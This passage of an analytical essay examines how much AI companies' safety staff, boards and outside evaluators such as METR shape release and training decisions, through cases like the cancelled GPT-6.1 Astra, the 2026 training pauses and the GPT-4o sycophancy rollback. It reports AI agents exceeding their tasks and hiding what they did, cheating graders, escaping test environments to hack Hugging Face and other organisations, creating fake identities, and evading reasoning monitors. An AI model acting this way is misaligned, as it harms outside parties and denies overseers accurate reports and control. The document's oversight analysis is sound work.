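The episode does not show that money will always defeat a board that puts safety first, because the board never asked employees to choose between money and safety. It asked them to accept the loss of a popular leader without an explanation. If it had published a frightening test result and had a trusted successor ready, many of them might have stayed. But the directors did not control what the company most needed. The staff could leave within days, and Microsoft supplied the computers. Any board that wants to stop a release against the chief executive's wishes will have to consider who might leave.

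Staff could also use their power to stop an unsafe release. Most OpenAI employees had no formal say over who ran the company, yet together they reversed the board's decision in less than a week. A large group of researchers who threatened to leave might be just as hard to resist, provided they agreed with one another and had somewhere else to work.

### Outside reviewers

Even a determined board gets most of its information from the company it oversees, but an outside evaluator can check that information. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

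METR later studied Anthropic much more closely to learn how much faster the company was improving its AI, and how much of the acceleration came from AI itself. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

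The question matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of progress. In the policy's example, the computing power used for training triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, two such years of progress happen in one, and effective computing power grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly contributed a lot to it and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

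In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

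In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but said it was less than twofold. Brinsa describes a less confident private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

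The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not a lie, but it left out the doubt that made the estimate worth worrying about. The private report included that doubt, which suggests that staff can assess a risk candidly without the public hearing what they think.

On November 2 Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and METR published its findings three days later. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not conduct the investigation, thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. On November 10 Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR may have hastened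 the admission, but so may the legal risk of misleading people about to buy shares.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It must get an outside review whenever a Risk Report on such models has significant redactions, and it has said it will take on ambitious security projects and keep comprehensive logs of its AI development. It must delay only in the two situations involving competitors. If strong rivals are close behind, it can argue that its lead is too small for the first situation to apply. It can avoid the second by pointing to any careless rival.

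Readers can't fully check METR's judgement either. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the findings harder to verify. METR also worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers' AI research, which is a real safety reason for the redactions. But they also protect its commercial advantage, and an outsider can't tell which purpose any of them serves.

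On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, and that it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees now have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The new terms are better for METR than the old ones. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report, although it redacted nothing. Anthropic gave up that veto under the October arrangement, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). It can still require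 redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had rejected the comparison a month before Anthropic announced the terms. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and, most importantly, that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The social ties have not prevented METR from criticising Anthropic's reports, but the objection about authority is much harder to answer. A bank supervisor's agency can order the bank to change what it does, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish what it finds.

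Publication still helps safety staff somewhat. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. If the chief executive dismisses a researcher's warning, the researcher can therefore show the evidence to METR, whose report the chief executive cannot veto. He can still release the model, but he has to expect METR to tell the public about the warning.

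## Checking releases that were delayed, limited or cancelled

Leaders' past responses to bad news from staff come closest to measuring *a*, the share of serious findings they act on. Since 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed, restricted or cancelled several models, citing safety. In each case, it matters what safety staff found, who decided, how long any delay lasted, what the company lost, and what besides safety could explain the decision. The product may not have been ready, or the company may have wanted publicity, feared legal trouble or lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model.

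A decision to delay, limit or cancel a release is evidence that safety staff matter only if leaders would have decided differently without them. For example, OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, but it wrote in the system card that the US government had asked for the limited preview, so the decision may not reflect the safety staff's influence.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

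OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. An update, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. It was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had cancelled the release, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

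Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within an authorised task. It used outside tools and services and took actions that went beyond its assignment, without asking permission. The other tested whether the model was honest about its work, and it tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. Each fault makes the other worse. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to complete a spreadsheet, and the agent searches a colleague's email for a missing figure. If the agent admits this, the user can at least apologise and change the password, but if it reports that the figure was already in the spreadsheet, nobody will know there is anything to put right.

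Jain said OpenAI had to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle, according to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. An agent that gives up at every obstacle is not much use, but one trained to keep going may learn to bypass restrictions it should respect. The fault was therefore closely related to the persistence OpenAI wanted to sell, which makes it harder to remove than an ordinary bug.

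Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. OpenAI's framework gives the choice to the chief executive or a delegate, and OpenAI has published no record of who argued for what. The framework may have left little choice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had put GPT-6 Astra at the company's "Critical" level for hacking, meaning the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote that models this capable need protection against their own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users. GPT-6.1 Astra was very probably at the same level, since the versions before and after it both were, and its greater tendency to exceed its task is the kind of risk that protection is meant to address.

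The next Astra model came out in the middle of November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned, depending on which day in October OpenAI had in mind. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) reports that OpenAI went into its conference without its best new product and that users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI still had a new model to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old. It also kept an expensive part of the work, because it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model (the network after the first stage of training, before developers shape its behaviour).

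OpenAI could have cancelled the model for other reasons. Jackson expected people to call the announcement a stunt to excite investors, but he doubted that it was, because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Legal and political risk is a more plausible reason. Three days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites, and even a company that cared only about lawsuits might have hesitated to launch a model more prone to exceeding its instructions. OpenAI may also have cancelled the model because an agent that misreports its work is a poor product. A shortage of computing power seems an unlikely reason, since OpenAI had just paused some of its training, which if anything freed machines.

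The safety staff mattered under all of these explanations, because a company can only fear the consequences of a fault it knows about, and a demonstration would not have revealed this one. Without the tests, OpenAI would probably have launched in October and learned about the problem from its customers. Legal and commercial worries may still have made it much easier for the staff to persuade OpenAI's leaders. So the cancellation is good evidence that those leaders act on a bad test result when ignoring it would be dangerous for the company, but weaker evidence of what they do when the risk to the company is lower.

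### What OpenAI fixed by November

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, not the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.) Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those in which a model works on long tasks by itself. If GPT-6.1 Astra was clearly worse than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI seems to have reversed most of the decline in about seven weeks.

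OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for dishonesty, but it released both GPT-6.2 models with a milder, related problem. They were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for customers' "hardest projects", where obstacles are most common. The card's headline comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much more honest the replacement is than the cancelled model.

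Two other results make the similar scores less reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in real use. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. He sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to stop its models evading the monitor, though he thinks monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

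GPT-6 Astra is not a demanding standard anyway. OpenAI had called it the company's most aligned model so far, and had some reason to. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-6 Astra never tried to break into the surrounding security systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56 percent of runs. But on the day of the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attacked targets without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson's summary, it invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. If OpenAI judges each model mainly against the one before, a fault it misses in one model becomes part of the standard for the next.

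### The objection that no company should decide alone

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision and deserves credit. He also thinks it is "negligent and naive" to let any private company decide whether a potentially dangerous model is safe enough to release. He points out that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to keep its agents under control and had been slow to tell Australian officials that they had accessed government medical data. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, he argues, Anthropic might take advantage of a cancelled launch, and Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have strong reasons to rush out whatever they have. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they can be released.

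A reader replied that only OpenAI can decide not to release the model, because OpenAI made it. That is roughly how American law works now, but Jackson is describing how the law should work. A better reply is that a government may be less cautious than a company's own safety staff. In the same week, President Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Government licensing would protect people from a reckless company only if officials were willing to refuse a licence. It could still be worth adding to the company's own tests, provided a company could always be stricter than the regulator.

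Safety staff may have done well in September, but Jackson's objection is about how much anyone should rely on them. Jain's team could change what OpenAI sold in October, but it had no say over what a rival did with the extra weeks.

### Two models held back in 2022

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The company wrote in the model's system card that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. More than 50 outside experts tried to get dangerous answers from the model, and OpenAI trained it to refuse many more of their requests. But training in those months also made GPT-4 a more accurate and useful product, so it's hard to say how much of the delay was for safety.

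The delay was also incomplete. Microsoft tried out an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI, as it admitted to *The New York Times* in 2024. In November 2022, while GPT-4 was still in testing, OpenAI launched ChatGPT on an older model and set off the race that safety staff had feared. Forecasters whom OpenAI consulted predicted that holding GPT-4 back for another six months would help slow that race. OpenAI published their prediction in the system card but released the model without the extra delay.

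Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It held Claude back because it worried that a release would make other companies hurry, not because anyone had found a dangerous flaw. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made such systems familiar and the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. The delay lasted most of a year and probably lost Anthropic its best chance to lead the consumer market.

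This is an unusually clear case of a company giving something up, although Anthropic was then a small research company with no sales operation and would have struggled to serve millions of users. It is weaker evidence about the effect of safety staff, because the founders who made the decision had started the company out of concern about safety, and no researcher had to persuade a reluctant chief executive. The decision also delayed the race only briefly, because OpenAI started it within months.

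### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2025, Anthropic's testers could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help a person with basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon. In one trial, people who planned an attack with its help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic's policy at the time required its ASL-3 safeguards unless the company could rule out such abilities. Anthropic switched the safeguards on when it released the model on 22 May. These included filters that screen conversations about such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model.

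The policy helped staff because they only had to convince executives that nobody could show the model was safe, not that it was dangerous. Anthropic also had little commercial reason to add the filters, which use computing power and sometimes block biologists' legitimate questions, though fear of liability could explain part of the decision. The safeguards caused no known delay because Anthropic had been preparing them for months. It had also relaxed the security standard eight days before the release. The Opus 4 case therefore shows that Anthropic would accept a continuing expense on its testers' evidence, but not whether it would have delayed a launch.

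Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it kept its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale. The model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software that Anthropic offered it only to approved organisations, which could then repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, and said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.

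Sceptics have two plausible alternative explanations for a limited release. A company that is short of computing power may prefer to sell an expensive model to a few large customers, and announcing that a model is too dangerous for the public is very good advertising. OpenAI gave a similar warning about GPT-2 in 2019 and released the full model later that year. But Mythos Preview found real flaws that software maintainers could check for themselves, so the warning was not only advertising. Even if Anthropic had mixed motives, somebody had to test the model's hacking ability before anyone could decide who should have access.

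### The training pauses of 2026

Unlike a cancelled launch, a training pause affects what the company itself is building. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and then resumed smaller work under stricter controls. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, until 28 August. Other research and product work continued throughout.

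OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Experts estimate that the computing used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring is a more lasting expense, adding an average of 20 percent to the computing that parts of training require.

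OpenAI also had two different safety reasons for slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and that it would pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The test result triggered an obligation in OpenAI's framework, which is how safety staff are supposed to work. The two-week pause, by contrast, followed an attack on another company, and OpenAI would have had to repair its test environments even if it had employed no alignment researchers.

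Anthropic's pause was narrower. After incidents it disclosed in July, it stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models, along with some hacking tests, for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this had resumed by 1 September. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and they had to meet set criteria before they could go back. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. Because Anthropic competes on features, stopping that work is more convincing evidence that it takes safety seriously than a statement of concern would be.

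Prospective share sales gave both companies a reason to look responsible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that they now seemed to be competing to look most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to the open letter that employees of the leading companies had signed in July. If they are right, staff influenced the pauses by acting together in public, which is a different kind of influence from a tester's report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs slowdowns outsiders can predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions".

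OpenAI paused again on 25 September, hours after it disclosed the incidents on government websites. It gave no date for restarting. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. Two pauses in three months could mean that its leaders had become quicker to act, or that the August repairs had not been good enough. Condon reported that the incidents under review dated from the summer, so they don't show which explanation is right.

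A rule about who can stop a training run is the change most likely to outlast the pauses. OpenAI's monitors now have to alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run or test. This lets a small group on duty halt an experiment without first persuading an executive. The rule will be less useful if tired staff, with an expensive run waiting, are too quick to decide that an alarm is false.

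### The cases that outsiders don't see

All of these cases are public because a company announced them, a journalist uncovered them or somebody later talked, so they can't be used to calculate *a*. Suppose that staff at a company raise 20 serious warnings and leaders act on 6 of them, so that *a* is 30 percent. The company announces 5 of the 6 because they make it look careful, and 1 of the 14 ignored warnings leaks. Outsiders then know of 6 warnings and see that leaders acted on 5, or 83 percent. They would conclude that leaders act on most warnings, although leaders ignored 14 of the 20.

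The public record can also understate how often leaders act on warnings. When testers find a problem and colleagues train it out before launch, there is often no delay and nothing to announce. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic largely fixed the problem before the launch, and the public learned of it only because the company described it in the system card. If leaders approve many such fixes but the only stories that leak are about warnings they ignored, they look worse than they are. Without a count of all the warnings, an outsider can't tell whether this error is larger than the opposite one.

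Anthropic's pause shows that comparisons between companies can depend on when each one discloses what it did. In mid-August, the day after OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic was saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, probably including when it said this. Anyone comparing the two companies in August would have concluded that only OpenAI had paused anything. A regulator could fix part of this problem by requiring companies to record every serious warning and the decision that followed, even if the details stayed confidential.

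### Models that stay inside the company

A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally. Anthropic did safety research with the first Claude for months before the public could try it. OpenAI's staff used GPT-4 for programming, sales and customer support before its launch. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept the base model for further development. It also used the GPT-6.2 models internally, under controls that Mowshowitz describes as similar to those for customers.

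For some dangers, a company's internal use of an unreleased model hardly matters. A criminal can't ask the model for help with a virus unless he steals it or works for the company. But a model that exceeds its instructions and hides what it has done is dangerous to whoever uses it, and a frontier AI company may give it access to source code, security systems and the training of its successor. Delaying a release may also lengthen the time when only employees can discover what is wrong with the model, and an employee who thinks it is unsafe may find it hard to tell anyone outside the company.

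Jain seems to accept the point. She said OpenAI wants its development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Meeting that standard is much harder than withholding a product, because a company can cancel a launch quickly but needs its newest models every day to write code and run experiments. The training pauses are therefore better evidence about internal risk than any cancelled release, although both companies continued much of their other work during those weeks.

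## Checking harms that safety staff did not prevent

The training pauses followed break-ins that safety staff had failed to prevent. Whether such a failure means the staff are useless depends on how it happened. Perhaps nobody looked for the flaw, or testers looked but ran out of time. Perhaps testers noticed something and executives overruled them, or somebody used the model without asking them. Hiring another good researcher might solve the first problem, but the others depend much more on how much time and authority executives give the people they already employ.

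### The update that flattered its users

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them relied on it for deeply personal advice. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

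OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures and reinforcing the answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

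Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the pre-launch tests measured flattery, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI also asks experts to spend time talking to each new model, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI chose the good results over their unease and launched the update, which it later described as "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the expert testers.

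A company can sometimes be right to overrule a hunch. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates are bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 4 of those and about 19 of the 95 good ones. Only 4 of the 23 updates that worry them are then bad, and a company that cancelled all 23 would lose 19 good ones. But OpenAI could have held the update back for a week while somebody worked out what was bothering the testers. The delay would probably have done very little harm, because OpenAI had thought the update too subtle to announce in advance, so no customer was waiting for it.

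The uneasy testers were experienced model designers, so they may not have been safety staff in the sense used here. They lacked the authority to delay a launch over a vague objection. The safety staff's problem was that they had not yet built a test that could stop a launch over a known risk.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. Until then, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches directly. Seventeen months later it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was dishonest about its work. The new rule may not have caused that decision, but testers who reported that a model was dishonest in 2026 had a much stronger position than testers in 2025.

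### Testing in days instead of months

The time allowed for safety testing had already been an issue with the original GPT-4o, released in May 2024. That July, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the paper. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that a week had been enough to complete them but was not the best way to do them.

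In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

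OpenAI had a point, because a program can run a thousand standard questions overnight, but it can only run tests that somebody has already devised. The flattering update passed its automated tests in the same month that OpenAI gave that answer. Suppose that each week a team has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw that no existing test covers. Over 26 weeks, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁶, or about 94 percent. Automation barely changes those figures unless it leaves people more time to explore.

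Neither newspaper traced a serious accident to the shorter tests. Much of the criticism was anonymous, and testers in most industries would probably like more time. The two reports are therefore evidence more of weak protection than of harm. They suggest that OpenAI's testers could not move their deadline, and a larger team would still have had only a few days to find unexpected problems.

### A trial that skipped the safety board

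Microsoft tested a model in India without the joint safety board's approval. It at first denied that the model was an early version of GPT-4, and admitted it only after *The New York Times* published the allegation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper that the board learned of the test through reports that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was behaving strangely towards users. He said the board then did nothing to stop a wider release.

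The board could not have prevented a trial it didn't know about, however good its members were at finding flaws. OpenAI could have made the board's approval a technical condition of using the model, so that compliance didn't depend on a partner's goodwill. But if Kokotajlo is right about what happened next, the board also failed to use its authority once it knew about the trial. The strange behaviour in India was an early warning. The new Bing insulted and threatened some of its users after Microsoft launched it in February 2023.

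### The message board at OpenAI

The most serious failures came in 2026, when models from several companies entered outside organisations' systems during tests. The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In July OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, without many of the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution.

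OpenAI meant its agents, copies of a model that each work on a task without human help, to work separately and offline. Some of those that got stuck found a way onto the internet and shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. METR and Redwood Research investigated what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had learned to cheat within hours, but feared that the automatic scorer would reject the resulting answers. They most often said they joined the attack to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so this effort gained them nothing.

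OpenAI thinks its training may have contributed. In one earlier training run, agents sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of their environment, which would have encouraged them to do it again.

Staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Staff on duty traced a 27 June security alert to agents using the board but decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and hacking tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know what the board was or why it mattered. By 8 July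 the agents had set up another board.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until four days later, on 20 July, after a separate alert on 19 July. It told Hugging Face at once and the public on 21 July.

In OpenAI's account, different people had different pieces of the evidence, and the staff who decided on 27 June to let the test continue misjudged what they had found. The account gives no sign that an executive overruled a tester who wanted to stop. A clearer rule about who must be told might have helped more than adding another researcher. OpenAI has since written such a rule, along with its 30-minute rule for pausing a run.

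OpenAI also had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had at the time might have done worse, because the company has since improved them knowing what happened. Even so, the episode reflects fairly well on the people who built the monitors, though poorly on the company.

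All of this relies heavily on OpenAI's own account of what its staff did. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research covered the agents' behaviour, but not the safeguards or the company's response.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three, the earliest from April, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. An outside company called Irregular had built that environment. Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one case it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another it put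 harmful software online, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August because it was assembling records for METR to examine.

| Incident (all 2026) | When it happened | When testers recognised it | When they told the public |
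|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Message board from May, attack in July | First signs in late May, connection to the attack on 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three | Earliest in April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | September |
| UK AI Security Institute | Late July | Within about a week | 4 August |

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, arguing that Claude had believed, arguably with good reason, that it was in a simulation. In September Anthropic took much of that back. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had put the harmful software online, continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.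 They concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. In July Anthropic had also found it somewhat reassuring that an unreleased model stopped by itself once it recognised a real target. That may have been luck, because the model continued its attack in most of the reruns.

This correction is good evidence that alignment researchers can be useful after a failure. Without them, Anthropic could have kept its first explanation, which was more comfortable for a company about to sell shares. But METR was about to investigate the same incidents, so Anthropic had reason to find the mistake first.

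The researchers' checks before release gave no warning of faults this severe, although they had seen milder versions of both in earlier models. They had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no intended solution within its bounds. They have now added one. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event. It would have missed the worst incident because it accepted Mythos 5's insistence that nothing was real.

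Better alignment research might one day solve that problem. The open internet connection was a much more ordinary mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have checked the connection before the tests and watched the logs during them. Neither step requires a theory of how AI systems reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* treats the four cases as one problem with an outside supplier, which explains how Claude got online but not why it carried on once it was there.

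Meta also confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked a real company during testing, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered companies' systems, according to *The Indian Express*. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents, and Anthropic then urged other developers to search their records. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, mainly because nobody had searched for it, even though the company had some of the best-known safety researchers in the industry.

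### Why commercial pressure is only part of the explanation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no launch date to meet or investors to please, made a similar mistake when it misjudged what AI agents would do in a test. In late July, while AISI was testing Anthropic and OpenAI models, agents tried to insert malicious code into a shared software project and created false identities to pressure the person who maintained it, according to Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*.

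The danger was also foreseeable. In March AISI had published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a closed test environment. On the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its own hacking evaluations. Researchers knew that agents cheated and might escape, but they had not secured their tests against both happening at once.

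These break-ins happened during safety tests, which is awkward for defenders of safety staff. A company with no safety staff might not have run the tests, and Hugging Face might not have been broken into in July. But OpenAI's agents had already built a message board and reached the internet during ordinary training in May and June. A company that skipped the hacking tests would still have had agents that behaved this way, and would have known less about them.

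### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra had behaved well in OpenAI's recreation of the July attack, but in the simulations that AISI published in late September, it attacked shared software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, was concerned even though the model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation and so might have been only playing along. Jackson quotes him as saying that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that it attacked even "targets it stated were real". Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 is another reason not to be reassured when a model says that nothing is real.

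The two results are compatible because the tests differed. OpenAI had recreated an attack that it already understood, while AISI gave the model a chance to deceive people who maintain shared software. A model can learn to avoid the first kind of misconduct and still be capable of the second. On 9 September, when customers had already been using the model for six days, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which correctly said that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

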